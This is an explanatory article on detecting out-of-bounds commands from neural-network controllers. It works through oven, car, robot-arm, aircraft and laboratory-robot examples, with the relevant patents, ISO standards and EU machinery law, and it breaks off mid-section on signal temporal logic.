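# Detecting out-of-bounds outputs of neural controllers with rules, learned detectors and combinations of the two

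## What a neural controller puts out and when an output is out of bounds

A neural controller is a neural network whose outputs a machine carries out as commands. The network is a long calculation with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Its makers train it by running the calculation on many examples and adjusting the weights until the results are right. Nobody has to write a rule for getting from input to output, which makes neural controllers attractive for jobs where such a rule is hard to write, such as steering by camera or gripping a soft object. But a network that does well on its training examples can still fail on a new input. An unusual sensor reading can produce a command that overheats an oven or makes a car swerve.

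One remedy is to add a detector that runs alongside the network while the machine operates and raises an alarm when a command, or the machine's resulting state, crosses a limit. In the United States patent *Self-correcting controller systems and methods of limiting the operation of neural networks*, Abeloe (2019) justifies such a detector on the grounds that a conventional network, once trained, has no effective way of recognising a wrong output, and the system around it has no effective way of correcting one.

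### Once round the control loop

In a hypothetical oven, a neural network sets the temperature of the heating element. Once a second, one probe measures the temperature of the air in the chamber and another measures the temperature inside the food. The network combines the two readings with the recipe's target and outputs a command, which is a single number such as 260, the temperature in degrees Celsius that the element should reach. A power switch, called the actuator in control engineering, feeds current to the element until it reaches 260 °C. The element heats the air, the air heats the food, and a second later the probes take new readings that already reflect the last command. In an hour of baking, this loop repeats 3,600 times.

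Mistakes in a control loop can build up because each command changes the next reading. A heater command that is 40 degrees too high for one second has no measurable effect on the food, but the same mistake repeated for ten minutes burns it, even if each command looks acceptable on its own. The element also stays hot after the command drops, so the air can keep warming and pass a limit even though the network's output is already low and correct.

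The oven in Abeloe's patent works in much the same way. It has a food probe, air thermometers, a network that takes in their readings, and a controller that uses the network's output to turn the heating up, down, on or off. A processor compares the output with a predetermined range, chosen to keep the oven from overheating.

A car's controller must turn readings from cameras, radar and wheel sensors into steering torque, throttle and brake commands many times a second. A robot's controller outputs a list of numbers at each step, with a command for every joint. A current example is the Google DeepMind system introduced in Parada's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026). According to Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026), a humanoid robot running this system picked metal brackets out of bins and set them in trays on working Mercedes-Benz production lines, with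 96% success. That figure measures how well the robot did the job and doesn't show whether its commands stayed in bounds, since a robot can drop a bracket with every joint within its limits or fill a tray correctly after swinging an arm too fast past a person.

### Three meanings of "out of bounds"

Suppose the oven's maker sets two operating bounds. The command to the element must lie between 20 and 400 °C, and the air in the chamber must not exceed 250 °C. Calling an output of this oven "out of bounds" could mean any of three things.

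"Out of bounds" could mean that the command lies outside its permitted range. If the network outputs 430 and the limit is 400, comparing the two numbers is enough to detect the violation. A designer can also prevent this case by building the network's last layer so that its output always stays within a fixed interval.

"Out of bounds" could also mean that a permitted command takes the machine outside its limits. A command of 380 °C is sensible when the oven is cold, but if the air is already at 245 °C, holding that command for a minute pushes the air past the 250 °C limit. No fixed range for the command can prevent this without also forbidding 380 °C when the oven is cold.

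Finally, the command may merely be unlike what the network normally produces. This network's commands nearly always fall between 240 and 280 °C in the middle of baking a loaf of bread. If it instead puts out 120 °C for ten seconds, neither bound is at risk of being crossed, and the bread takes slightly longer. The unusual command may be a symptom of trouble, such as an input that is out of distribution, meaning unlike the network's training data. It may equally be a sound response to a dish that nobody has cooked in this oven before.

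These often coincide, but each can occur without the others:

- **Only the command breaks its range.** The makers trained the network on a larger model whose element could go to 450 °C, so at every cold start it puts out 430 for a few seconds. The air is at 30 °C, nowhere near its limit, and 430 is entirely typical of this network at this moment.
- **Only the machine leaves its limits.** A cook pushes a frozen dish up against the air probe. The probe reads 215 °C while the rest of the chamber is at 249 and rising. The network responds to a reading of 215 with a command of 300, as it always does and as the range allows, and the air passes 250.
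- **Only the command is unusual.** This is the case of the 120 °C command during the bread.

A detector that compares the command with 400 catches only the cold start, and one that measures how familiar a command is catches only the 120. Neither catches the frozen dish. A check on the air temperature also misses it if the check uses the same probe, but a second thermometer in another corner of the chamber would catch it.

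The first two cases breach an operating bound. The unusual command does not, but if unusual commands tend to come shortly before breaches, a detector can use them as an early warning. Whether they do depends on the particular network and machine, and can only be determined by testing.

### Scores, thresholds and alarms

At each turn *t* of the loop, every detector reads some of the controller's inputs, internal values and outputs and computes one number from them, the score *s*(*t*). It raises an alarm if *s*(*t*) > *τ*, where *τ* is a threshold.

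For the upper limit on the oven's command, the score is the command itself and *τ* is 400. For the air limit, the score could be the air temperature that a model of the oven predicts one minute ahead, with *τ* set to 250. For familiarity, the score could be the command's distance from the average command, divided by the standard deviation. If commands while baking bread average 260 with a standard deviation of 10, a command of 120 scores |120 − 260| / 10 = 14, far above a threshold of, say, 4.

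Some detectors base the score on the network's own confidence. Abeloe suggests discarding an output when confidence in it falls below a set level, such as 60%. In the form above, the score is one minus the confidence and the threshold is 0.4. Any error in the confidence carries over to the score, so a wrong output gets a low score if the network is confident in it.

A related patent, Apex Artificial Intelligence Industries' *Controller systems and methods of limiting the operation of neural networks*, describes another score, the difference between the outputs of two networks with substantially the same structure and training. Both networks run on the same inputs, a third network compares their outputs, and the system shuts down the first network if the difference exceeds a predetermined level. Two near-identical networks will tend to make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weak evidence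 that a command is right. Disagreement is more informative because it suggests that someone or something has altered one of the networks, so Abeloe lists it as a sign of a security breach.

With an alarm or no alarm on one side, and a breach or no breach on the other, there are four possible outcomes.

| | A bound was crossed | No bound was crossed |
|---|---|---|
| **Alarm** | True alarm: the air passes 250 °C and the detector stops the bake in time | False alarm: the detector stops a bake that was going well |
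| **No alarm** | Missed event: the air passes 250 °C and the oven carries on | Correct silence: an ordinary bake runs to its end |

Filling in such a table from real data requires choosing a unit to count. The unit can be a single turn of the loop, which at one turn per second gives 3,600 entries for an hour's baking, or a rollout, one complete run of a task, which gives one entry for the same hour. If a detector gives a false alarm on one turn during that hour, its false-alarm rate is 1 in 3,600 when counting turns, but when counting rollouts the whole bake counts as a false alarm. Two published rates are comparable only if they use the same unit.

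Detection delay is the time from the start of the breach to the alarm. If the air passes 250 °C at 18:40:00 and the alarm comes at 18:40:12, the delay is twelve seconds. The probe may add to the delay because it takes time to warm up, and so may the detector, if its designer made it wait for several high scores in a row so that one bad reading would not stop a bake. The acceptable delay depends on the machine. If the oven's door seal can stand thirty seconds above the limit, an alarm after twelve seconds is soon enough, but one after forty-five seconds is too late to help, and the event counts as missed. A car travelling at 30 metres a second covers 15 metres during a delay of only half a second.

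Where the detector runs also affects its latency. Gemini Robotics 2.5 runs on cloud servers, and UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for robots* notes that this adds latency to the processing of commands. A detector on the same servers would share that latency if it had to wait for the robot's sensor readings. A detector on the robot could check each command on arrival, before any motor moves.

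A detector that predicts breaches can raise an alarm before one happens. This is the most useful kind of alarm and the hardest to grade. Suppose the detector predicts that the air will pass 250 °C, the oven turns the element down, and the air peaks at 247 °C. The record of that bake doesn't show whether the air would have passed 250 °C without the alarm. Testers can check such predictions in a simulation, or in a trial where they let the oven carry on after the alarm.

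### "Triggering event" in the Apex patents

A *triggering event* is an event that a detector is meant to detect. The two patents above use the term this way. Both belong to Apex Artificial Intelligence Industries and stem from the same three provisional filings, which are preliminary applications that secure an early filing date. The first was filed on 29 December 2017. The US patent office granted Abeloe's patent on 9 April 2019.

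Abeloe calls a triggering event a form of "boundary condition", the simplest being a range within which the machine may use the network's output. The examples make clear that the event is the crossing of that range. The definition is also loose in a more important way because, according to the patent, a designer can express boundary conditions as hard operating limits of the machine, as the range of situations for which the network's makers trained it, or as a confidence level. Breaching an operating limit can do damage, while breaching either of the others is an indirect sign that an output may be wrong, like the unusual oven command.

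The patent sorts triggering events into five types, and outputs beyond operating bounds are only one of them. The others are:

- security breaches, such as an attempt to modify the controller;
- use beyond what a user's account allows;
- occasions for a change of mode, as when a self-driving car identifies a nearby vehicle with low confidence;
- adaptation to a user, where a spoken "update" can set off retraining on commands that worked.

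Nothing has gone wrong in the last of these, so Abeloe uses "triggering event" for anything that calls for action by the supervising part, from a shutdown to retraining the network. Out-of-bounds detection concerns the narrower sense, an output that breaks an operating bound.

Abeloe's examples of that narrower type require a detector to have very different information. When a refrigerator or oven controller tries to raise the temperature above the recommended level, the detector needs the command and one number to compare it with. When an oven switches on between 1 and 6 in the morning, or when a sensor shows that nobody is home, the heater setting may be an ordinary 180 °C, so the detector needs a clock or the presence sensor's reading. A driverless car must be able to change lanes, so to catch a lane-change command that the controller issues after receiving a proximity warning, the detector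 has to keep a record of recent warnings and check the command against it.

The list also includes a robot controller that creates a command to harm a human being. A single number can't define that bound, because a joint angle that is harmless in an empty room can injure someone standing beside the robot. A detector would need data on where people are and what the movement would do to them. Other entries are machines that produce content, such as a speech generator that produces curse words or a printer controller that produces counterfeit currency. Their bounds depend on what the output means.

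Abeloe's detector can be a set of logical steps, a neural network trained to recognise triggering events, or a combination of the two. From here on, a rule check is a detector whose condition a person wrote, a learned detector is one whose condition was fitted to data, and a hybrid detector combines the two. Abeloe describes a rule check on a neural network as a deductive mechanism controlling an inference mechanism, and a neural network supervising another as one inference mechanism controlling another. In the patent's speech generator, the detector is a neural network trained on a set of forbidden words. When it recognises one, it keeps the output from reaching the loudspeaker. Such a supervising network is itself trained, so it can fail on unfamiliar inputs for the same reasons as the network it supervises.

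This patent describes a design but reports no test of it. It gives no measured rates of false alarms or missed events and no detection delays, so it provides no grounds for preferring any of the three forms. It is useful as an early and fairly complete overview of the options.

### "Triggering condition" in ISO 21448

ISO 21448, the international standard on the "safety of the intended functionality" of road vehicles, uses a similar phrase with a different meaning. The standard covers hazards that arise even though no part has broken, because the specification has a gap or the technology is not good enough for the situation. ISO (2022) defines a *triggering condition* as a "specific condition of a scenario that serves as an initiator" for a later system reaction. That reaction must contribute either to hazardous behaviour or to a failure to prevent, or to detect and mitigate, a foreseeable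 kind of misuse, such as a driver falling asleep while supervising a motorway assistant.

The standard's example is an automatic emergency brake that mistakes a road sign on a highway for a vehicle ahead and brakes. The triggering condition is the circumstance that leads to the mistake. It activates a weakness in the system, here poor perception or misclassification, which produces a deficient output that contributes to hazardous behaviour by the vehicle, here the braking. A triggering event in the narrow sense occurs near the end of this chain, at the output or its effect. ISO's closest term for a bad output from one component is "output insufficiency". Triggering events and triggering conditions also differ in timing, because ISO defines an event as an occurrence at a point in time but allows a triggering condition to consist of several conditions that develop gradually.

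The terms are easy to confuse. FAME's *Triggering condition* (2024), an entry in an EU-funded automated driving glossary, lists "initiating event" and "activating event" as synonyms for ISO's term. The wording may also change, because the British edition, BSI's *Road vehicles. Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), is current but under review.

The standard does not apply to ovens, but in the frozen dish example, the triggering condition would be the dish resting against the probe, and the triggering event would be the air passing 250 °C, perhaps several minutes later. A detector that reads the controller's inputs might detect the condition, for instance because the air reading drops faster than air can cool. A detector that reads only the commands cannot, because this network always commands 300 °C at a reading of 215 °C.

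## Setting the bounds for appliances, vehicles and robots

Somebody has to choose the limits that a detector checks commands against. The hypothetical oven's limits of 400 °C for the element and 250 °C for the air are made up, but the maker of a real machine usually starts from safety standards. These mostly limit the harm itself, such as how hot a handle may get or how hard a robot may press on a hand, and the maker has to derive from them a limit on a command or a sensor reading.

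### Household appliances

IEC 60335, the main international safety standard for household appliances, limits the heat that reaches people and the building. Its general part has long allowed a metal handle that people hold briefly to get 35 degrees hotter than the room, and a plastic one 60 degrees hotter, because plastic passes heat to the skin more slowly. The standard also allows a wooden wall beside the appliance to warm by about 65 degrees in normal use.

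The standard also requires a test of abnormal operation, in which testers disable the control that normally limits the temperature and let the appliance run. In an oven with a neural controller, the network is part of that control, so the oven has to stay safe even if the network commands full heat indefinitely. Makers usually pass this test by fitting a thermal cut-out, a switch that opens the heater circuit at a fixed temperature the user can't adjust.

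A companion standard, IEC 60730, covers automatic controls and sorts their functions into classes. The appliance's safety does not depend on class A functions. Class B functions prevent an unsafe state, as a thermal cut-out does, and class C functions prevent special hazards such as explosions. The network's temperature control can stay in class A as long as the cut-out has its own sensor and switch. If the control and the cut-out shared a probe, the frozen dish would defeat both.

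Neither standard supplies the 250 °C limit for the air. Suppose the maker's tests show that the door seal starts to break down at 270 °C. The hottest corner of the chamber can be 10 degrees hotter than the air at the probe, the probe can read 3 degrees low, and the air can warm by another 7 degrees after the element switches off. Subtracting these margins gives 270 − 10 − 3 − 7 = 250. The margins here are invented. A maker would measure real ones on one model of oven, and a worn fan would change them. They also cover only the errors that the maker thought of. The frozen dish made the probe read 34 degrees low, far more than the 3-degree margin covers.

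A limit that protects the oven doesn't protect the food. Air at 240 °C is right for a pizza but burns a meringue. A cake bakes in 40 minutes at 180 °C but burns if it stays in for four hours, so a bound for cake has to include time. Food can also be too cold. Bacteria grow on a chicken that sits at 40 °C all afternoon, even though no command comes near 400 °C.

Who is at home also matters. A maker could forbid heating in an empty house, which is one of Abeloe's triggering events, but then someone who puts in a roast and goes for a walk would return to find it uncooked.

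### Cars

openpilot is a driver-assistance system, made by the company comma.ai, that uses neural networks to steer a car and control its speed. comma.ai's *Safety* sets out two main requirements, which the company reached through a hazard analysis. The driver must always be able to take back control at once, by braking or pressing a cancel button, and the car must not change its path too quickly for the driver to react safely. The second requirement leads to limits on the commands, which separate firmware in the car enforces.

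For its numerical limits, comma.ai follows ISO 11270, the standard for lane-keeping assistance, and ISO 15622, the standard for adaptive cruise control. It says that under the sideways limits, a car at maximum actuation takes 0.9 seconds to move 1 metre to the side.

If the sideways acceleration *a* is constant, the distance covered in time *t* is *d* = ½*at*². Solving for *a* gives

*a* = 2*d* / *t*² = 2 × 1 / 0.9² ≈ 2.5 m/s²,

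or about a quarter of the acceleration due to gravity.

ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* (2014), the text of ISO 11270, allows slightly more, 3 m/s². At a constant 3 m/s² the car would cover the metre in 0.82 seconds. The difference is due to a second limit, on jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. Jerk averaged over half a second should stay at or below 5 m/s³, so the acceleration can grow by at most 2.5 m/s² in any half second.

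In the fastest manoeuvre that stays within both limits, the acceleration jumps to 2.5 m/s², holds for half a second and then jumps to 3 m/s². In the first half second the car moves 0.31 m and reaches a sideways speed of 1.25 m/s. It covers the other 0.69 m in 0.38 seconds, for a total of 0.88 seconds. comma.ai doesn't show its calculation, but 0.88 rounds to its figure of 0.9 seconds.

The driver's reaction time enters through the same formula. If *d* is the sideways movement that is tolerable before the driver starts to correct, and *T* is the time the driver needs to react, the largest acceptable acceleration is 2*d* / *T*². With *d* = 1 m, this comes to:

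| Reaction time *T* | Largest acceptable acceleration |
|---|---|
| 0.9 s | 2.5 m/s² |
| 1.5 s | 0.9 m/s² |
| 2.0 s | 0.5 m/s² |

Doubling the reaction time cuts the acceptable acceleration to a quarter. *Safety* does not specify a reaction time, but a limit of 0.9 seconds per metre makes sense only if the driver is watching the road, so openpilot monitors the driver and gives an alert when it detects distraction.

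A car 1.8 m wide in the middle of a 3.5 m lane has 0.85 m to spare on each side, so a one-metre drift would take it over the line before this driver reacted. By then it would be moving sideways at 2.2 m/s, and a driver who steered back equally hard would drift another metre before the sideways movement stopped. Deylen's *Quantifying User Experience of Lane Support Systems* reports research by ANCAP, the car-safety rating body for Australia and New Zealand, that lists leftover sideways speed as a mark of a poor lane-keeping system because it can put the occupants in further danger. The same list includes steering that takes a lot of force to override. A limit based on reaction time assumes that the driver's correction works, so it also needs a limit on steering torque.

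The right limit on a steering command also depends on speed. A car following a curve of radius *r* at speed *v* has a sideways acceleration of *v*² / *r*. A steering angle that gives a 200 m radius produces 2 m/s² at 20 m/s, which is within ISO's limit, but 4.5 m/s² at 30 m/s, which exceeds it. A check with one fixed maximum angle would have to use the limit for the highest speed, and the car could then hardly turn a corner in town.

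A limit that suits ordinary driving can forbid the right move in an emergency. Suppose a ladder falls off a lorry 30 m ahead of a car travelling at 30 m/s, and the car has to move 2 m sideways to miss it. If sideways acceleration is limited to 2.5 m/s² for ordinary driving, this takes 1.26 seconds, in which the car travels 38 m and hits the ladder. Tyres on a dry road can provide about 7 m/s², which cuts the swerve to 0.76 seconds and 23 m, so the car misses the ladder. Stopping at 7 m/s² would take 64 m. A detector that correctly enforces the 2.5 m/s² limit would therefore block the only command that avoids the collision.

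In a car with openpilot, the driver is responsible for handling that swerve. The ISO standard requires that the driver can override the system at any time, including by turning the wheel, and it covers only systems that support a driver. A driverless car has no driver to react, so the argument for 2.5 m/s² doesn't apply, and the maker needs to base the limit on something else, such as tyre grip or the space around the car. ISO marked the standard for revision in 2025.

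The standard also requires the steering action to fade out smoothly when lane keeping switches to standby. A detector that enforced another requirement by abruptly cutting the steering torque to zero after an alarm would breach this rule.

### Robots beside people

For industrial robots that share a workspace with people, the limits come from ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification from 2016. ISO has since taken its contents into the 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots. The specification gives a maximum force and a maximum pressure for each region of the body. The pressure limits rest on experiments in which volunteers reported when pressure on a given spot began to hurt. Some of the values are:

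| Part of the body | Force while clamped | Pressure while clamped | Force in a brief impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 65 N | 110 N/cm² | not allowed |
| Chest (breastbone) | 140 N | 120 N/cm² | 280 N |
| Back of the hand | 140 N | 190 N/cm² | 280 N |
| Thigh | 220 N | 250 N/cm² | 440 N |

A force of 140 N is about the weight of 14 kg. The impact limits are higher because a person who isn't trapped can move away.

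Both force and pressure matter because the contact area can change. A padded gripper that presses on a hand with 100 N over 10 cm² produces 10 N/cm², which is harmless. If the gripper is holding a bracket whose edge touches the hand over only 0.4 cm², the same network command and the same 100 N produce 250 N/cm², which exceeds the limit.

Torque limits have the same problem. An arm that holds a 15 kg load at a distance of 0.8 m from its joint needs a torque of 15 × 9.81 × 0.8 ≈ 118 N·m for the load alone. If the load slips out of the gripper while a worker's hand is between the gripper and a shelf above, the same torque pushes the gripper upwards with 147 N, more than a hand should bear. A limit of 118 N·m allows both the safe lift and the dangerous push, and a limit low enough to protect the hand would stop the arm from lifting the load. The detector therefore needs input on whether the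 gripper is holding anything, as well as on where people are.

Makers can also keep an impact within limits by slowing the robot down. ISO/TS 15066 treats the collision as a mass hitting a spring, which gives a maximum speed of

*v* = *F* / √(*μk*).

Here *F* is the permitted impact force, *k* is the stiffness of the body region, and *μ* combines the moving mass of the robot with that of the body part: 1/*μ* = 1/*m*(robot) + 1/*m*(body). For the chest, the specification assumes a stiffness of 25,000 N/m and a mass of 40 kg. If the arm has an effective mass of 20 kg, *μ* is 13.3 kg and the maximum speed is 280 / √(13.3 × 25,000) ≈ 0.49 m/s. The same arm inside a cage might move at 2 m/s, so the bound makes each movement take about four times as long. Factories that can't accept the slower movement have to keep people away from the arm, or measure how close they are and slow the arm only when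 someone approaches.

Humanoid robots have even less guidance. Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026) reports on a guide for manufacturers that reviewed five ISO texts on the safety of humanoid and legged robots. ISO had published none of them when the guide was written, although humanoids were already working in factories.

### Hazards that are missing from the list

A maker can set a bound only for a hazard that somebody has identified, and systematic methods help to find hazards. In *Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System*, Becker, Yount and colleagues (2018) applied three such methods to a generic lane-centring system for the US road-safety agency. One method covers the ways each function could go wrong, another starts from the failure of each part, and the third identifies commands that are unsafe in a given situation. Although the system only keeps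 a car in its lane, the analysis produced five safety goals, 47 functional safety requirements and 26 additional ones.

One hazard in that analysis is too little steering, which lets the car leave the lane or the road. A maximum on the steering command can't detect this, since a command of zero is always below the maximum. Likewise, a maximum oven temperature can't detect that the chicken never gets hot enough. To catch such cases, the designer has to anticipate the situations in which they occur and set a lower limit for each.

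Other hazards come from uses that the maker didn't imagine. If someone stores plastic trays in the oven and forgets to remove them before preheating, the trays will melt at an ordinary 200 °C. The hypothetical oven stays within its air and element limits, and it has no sensor that can detect plastic.

Some harms, like the counterfeit money in Abeloe's printer example, have no natural scale. The danger of pouring one chemical into another, for instance, depends on what is already in the beaker. A designer can still write a rule against dangerous mixtures, but the rule refers to substances and containers, and the detector needs information about what the containers hold.

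All of this is a lot of work for the designer, and several proposals aim to automate it. In the patent from Apex Artificial Intelligence Industries, another neural network can determine the safe operating range. Two projects from 2026 are more concrete. One learns the limits from recordings of the machine, and the other extracts them from existing written rules.

### Learning an aircraft's envelope from data

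An aircraft's flight envelope is the range of speeds, angles and loads in which it flies predictably. Outside it, the aircraft may stall and start to spin. Engineers normally analyse test data, set limits by hand and tune protection functions that keep the aircraft inside them. *Reinforcement-learning-inspired Autonomous Flight Envelope Protection* (Antonakis and Kraïem, 2026) proposes a method that needs no explicit limits.

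Their method starts with recorded flights. A neural network learns from them to predict the aircraft's next state from its present state and the positions of its controls. The researchers then estimate how uncertain the network's parameters are by refitting it on resampled versions of the data. The uncertainty in the parameters produces an uncertainty in each prediction:

*S*(*Y*) = *J* *S*(*θ*) *J*ᵀ.

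*S*(*θ*) is the covariance of the parameters, a table of how much each one varies and how they vary together. *J* contains the sensitivity of each predicted quantity to each parameter, and *S*(*Y*) is the resulting covariance of the prediction. *S*(*Y*) is small in conditions that the recordings cover well and grows rapidly elsewhere.

The method uses this growth in place of a limit and accepts a state if *S*(*Y*) fits inside a reference covariance, which Antonakis and Kraïem set at ten times the value for the training data. For a single predicted quantity, the standard deviation may therefore be at most √10, or about 3.2, times the usual one. If a model of the oven normally predicts the air temperature to within 2 degrees, the equivalent rule would reject any command for which the uncertainty exceeds about 6.3 degrees.

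In flight, the program predicts the aircraft's path for the next four seconds. If the uncertainty along that path is too large, the program calculates which control changes would reduce the uncertainty and adds them to the pilot's commands. It repeats this ten times a second. A second term in the calculation keeps the corrections small, so that the program doesn't interfere in normal flight. Because the program corrects the commands itself, it doesn't need to raise an alarm.

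Antonakis and Kraïem tested this on a simulator of an aerobatic aircraft. The training data were four recordings, totaling only 362 seconds, in which a pilot deliberately provoked stalls. In a gentle test flight, the protected and unprotected commands were almost the same. In three other flights, the pilot's inputs were meant to cause a stall. Without protection, the angle of attack (the angle at which the air meets the wing) reached as much as 50 degrees. With protection, both this angle and the sideways angle of the airflow stayed below 15 degrees, within the stall-free range.

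These are good results for so little data, but there were only four test flights, all in simulation. The pilot's inputs were recordings, so the test doesn't show how a pilot would respond to the corrections. Antonakis and Kraïem offer no formal guarantee of stability, and a person still has to choose the factor of ten and the size of the correction steps. They found that the exact factor made little difference, since the uncertainty rises so steeply at the edge of the data.

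The more basic problem is that the method measures how well the network can predict the aircraft, not how safe the aircraft is. Predictability matches safety when most of the recordings show safe flight and the dangerous states are hard to predict. The training data included stalls, with angles of attack above 100 degrees, but these were probably too scattered and erratic for the network to learn. The method would fail on a danger that is easy to predict. If an oven burned bread the same way every time, a model trained on many burnt loaves would predict the next one with great confidence, and the method would place burning inside the envelope.

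Antonakis and Kraïem present it as an advantage that the envelope adapts to new test data. This saves a lot of work during flight testing, but it also means that whoever selects the data sets the bounds, perhaps without realising it.

### Compiling written rules into checks

Laboratories have written safety rules, but a robot's controller can't use them in that form. *LabGuard* (Yang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that translates these rules into checks that run before each of the robot's actions.

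A language model first turns the sentence into a record with six fields. For a rule against mixing hydrochloric acid with sodium hypochlorite, which is household bleach, the record contains:

- the type of rule (chemical incompatibility);
- the substances;
- the actions to which it applies (pouring, transferring and mixing);
- the condition to check (the receiving container must not already hold an incompatible substance);
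- the severity (high);
- the response (block the action).

A compiler then uses the type to select a ready-made check from a library and fills in the details from the other fields. When the robot's controller proposes to pour something, the check looks up the contents of the container and passes, modifies or blocks the action. The language model is used only for the translation. The check that runs on the robot is an ordinary rule check that a person can read beforehand.

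To train and test the translator, Yang and colleagues collected 203 rules from safety manuals, chemical databases, reference works and experts, and expanded them to 812 examples by rephrasing. Five people reviewed each example. On rules from a kind of source not used in training, the translator scored 79.4 out of 100 for identifying the actions a rule applies to. It reproduced the exact condition in only 23.1% of cases, although some of its other answers had the same meaning in different notation.

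Unsafe events fell from 39.5% to 23.8%. This is less impressive than it sounds because the 39.5% is the rate with checks that the same language model produced before the researchers trained it for the task, not the rate for a robot without checks. Simple keyword matching had a rate of 34.2%, so the trained model improved on it by about ten percentage points. The safety layer under test also recorded the unsafe events itself, so the count may omit events that it failed to recognise.

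A separate test with 100 prepared scenarios, 70 of them unsafe, is more informative. The checks from LabGuard's translator caught 41 of the unsafe scenarios, compared with 34 for keyword matching. When Yang and colleagues replaced the translator's output with correct records written by people, the checks caught 54. The other 16 got through in every version because the library had no suitable type of check, for example one that tracks a reaction that produces heat. A better language model could therefore fix only the 13 of LabGuard's 29 misses that were due to translation.

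In another experiment, a robot with a poorly trained controller had to pour a liquid in a scenario that provoked unsafe behaviour. The full system raised the robot's success rate from 10% to 40% and cut violations from 2.8 to 0.6 per attempt. The most effective single part, a filter that keeps the arm within limits on position, joint angles and speed, cut violations to 0.9 on its own. These limits are conventional numerical bounds, and the language model had no part in setting them.

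All the tests took place in simulation, where the program has exact data on what each container holds. In a real laboratory, the robot would have to rely on labels, cameras or records, and a mislabelled bottle would pass the check. LabGuard saves designers from coding rules that somebody has already written down, but they still have to find the hazards that nobody wrote down and equip the robot to sense them.

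### What EU law requires of machines that learn

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, turns some of these design questions into legal duties. It applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces the Machinery Directive of 2006. It has special requirements for control systems with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that can operate with varying levels of autonomy:

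- they must not cause the machine to act outside its "defined task and movement space";
- they must be able to record data on safety-related decisions by their safety software, and the data must remain available for a year;
- it must be possible to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe.

The Regulation gives no numbers for the task and movement space. The manufacturer must work them out in a risk assessment that covers foreseeable misuse and expected changes in the machine's behaviour as it learns. For a robot mower, the space is easy to picture. Heute's *Mähroboter* explains that a self-learning mower must never leave its work area and start mowing the pavement. For a robot arm that handles different objects near people, the movement space could be a volume around its base, but the task is harder to define.

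The manufacturer must also set the limits of the safety functions during the risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may then change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, including during a learning phase. A factory robot whose envelope widened automatically with new data, as in the ONERA method, could easily break this rule. A design in the patent from Apex Artificial Intelligence Industries fits the rule better. Its network can keep learning, but once the processor that detects triggering events is installed, nobody can modify it.

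The Regulation excludes most household appliances, cars and aircraft, so it would not apply to the hypothetical oven in a home kitchen or to openpilot. It is unclear which of the remaining machines count as self-evolving. The certification company Intertek (2025) points out that the text contains no explicit technical definition of the term, and argues that it covers much more than many technologists would assume. A manufacturer whose network stops learning before it leaves the factory can't assume that the special requirements don't apply.

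A learned detector that serves as a safety component may also take longer to approve than a rule check that does the same job. The Regulation's strictest list includes safety components with self-evolving behaviour that use machine learning to perform a safety function, and an outside body must always assess these. Logic units with hand-written rules are on a second list, and manufacturers can assess these themselves if they follow a recognised standard that covers all the relevant requirements.

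According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026 moves the technical requirements for high-risk AI in machines from the EU's AI Act to the Machinery Regulation. The European Commission has until 2 August 2028 to add them. The Regulation's starting date has not changed. EU machinery law still applies in Northern Ireland, whose Department for the Economy analyses the amendment in *Published Replacement EU Act Assessment of Impact* (2026). The analysis notes that AI counts as high-risk only if it is in a machine on the Regulation's two lists and either performs a safety function or could endanger people or property by failing. The UK government expects that few machines currently meet these conditions.

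## Hand-written rules that check each command

After the maker chooses the bounds, a computer has to test every command against them. The simplest way is to write the conditions by hand as inequalities, which differ mainly in which readings and how much past data they need. Below, *u*(*t*) is the command on turn *t* of the loop, and all the oven's figures are invented.

### Range, rate and agreement

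A range check accepts a command if it lies between a lower limit *L* and an upper limit *H*:

*L* ≤ *u*(*t*) ≤ *H*.

For the oven's element, *L* is 20 and *H* is 400. The check needs no sensor or memory, but its wording matters. If a network's arithmetic breaks down, it can output "not a number", a special value that computers produce for operations such as dividing zero by zero. Any test of whether this value is larger or smaller than another is false. The rule "raise an alarm if the command is above 400" therefore lets it through, while "accept the command only if it is between 20 and 400" rejects it.

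A rate check limits the change from one turn to the next:

|*u*(*t*) − *u*(*t* − 1)| ≤ *R*.

If *R* is 20 degrees, a jump from 260 to 390 in one second breaks the rule although both commands are in range. Baking never calls for such a jump, so it probably comes from a fault such as a loose probe wire. The rule also slows cold starts, so going from 20 to 400 takes 19 seconds. Designers often allow faster changes in the safe direction, which for an oven is down.

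The check should compare each command with the last one that reached the heater. Suppose the network outputs 390 twice in a row and the check blocks the first command. If it then compares the second command with the blocked one, it detects no change and lets 390 through a second later.

An agreement check compares the command with a measurement *m*(*t*) of the same quantity:

|*u*(*t*) − *m*(*t*)| ≤ *G*.

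If the element has its own thermometer, a gap of more than 50 degrees between the commanded and measured temperatures may mean that the element has burnt out or the power switch has stuck. The element needs time to heat up, so the rule should flag the gap only after it has lasted for, say, five minutes.

The same inequality can compare two sensors. For example, a rule can require that two air thermometers differ by at most 15 degrees. The frozen dish makes one probe read 34 degrees low, and the rule catches this before the air passes 250 °C. However, the rule doesn't show which thermometer is wrong.

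### Permission and rules over time

Some commands are acceptable only in certain circumstances. A designer can represent these with a variable *c*(*t*) that is 1 when heating is allowed and 0 otherwise:

*u*(*t*) ≤ 20 + 380 *c*(*t*).

The limit is 400 with permission and 20 (off) without it. The oven might set *c* to 1 only when the door is shut and somebody has pressed start. Abeloe's examples of an oven that switches on at night or in an empty house fit this form. Most of the design work goes into deciding what changes *c*. Opening the door should set *c* to 0, but closing the door shouldn't set *c* back to 1, or the oven could start heating again after someone had opened it for cleaning.

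Other rules concern a stretch of time. The air might be allowed above 240 °C for a short while, but not for three minutes on end. Signal temporal logic, which Oded Maler and Dejan Ničković introduced in 2004, is a notation for such rules. It adds two operators to ordinary inequalities: G, for "always", and F, for "at some point". If *T* is the air temperature, the rule becomes

G F[0,3] (*T* ≤ 240),

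or "at every moment, the air is at or below 240 °C at some point within the next three minutes".

The notation also gives a number, called the robustness, for how far a signal is from breaking the rule. For *T* ≤ 240 at a single moment, the robustness is 240 − *T*. F takes the largest value in its time window, because one good moment is enough. G takes the smallest value, because every moment has to pass. Here is a short record with one reading a minute:

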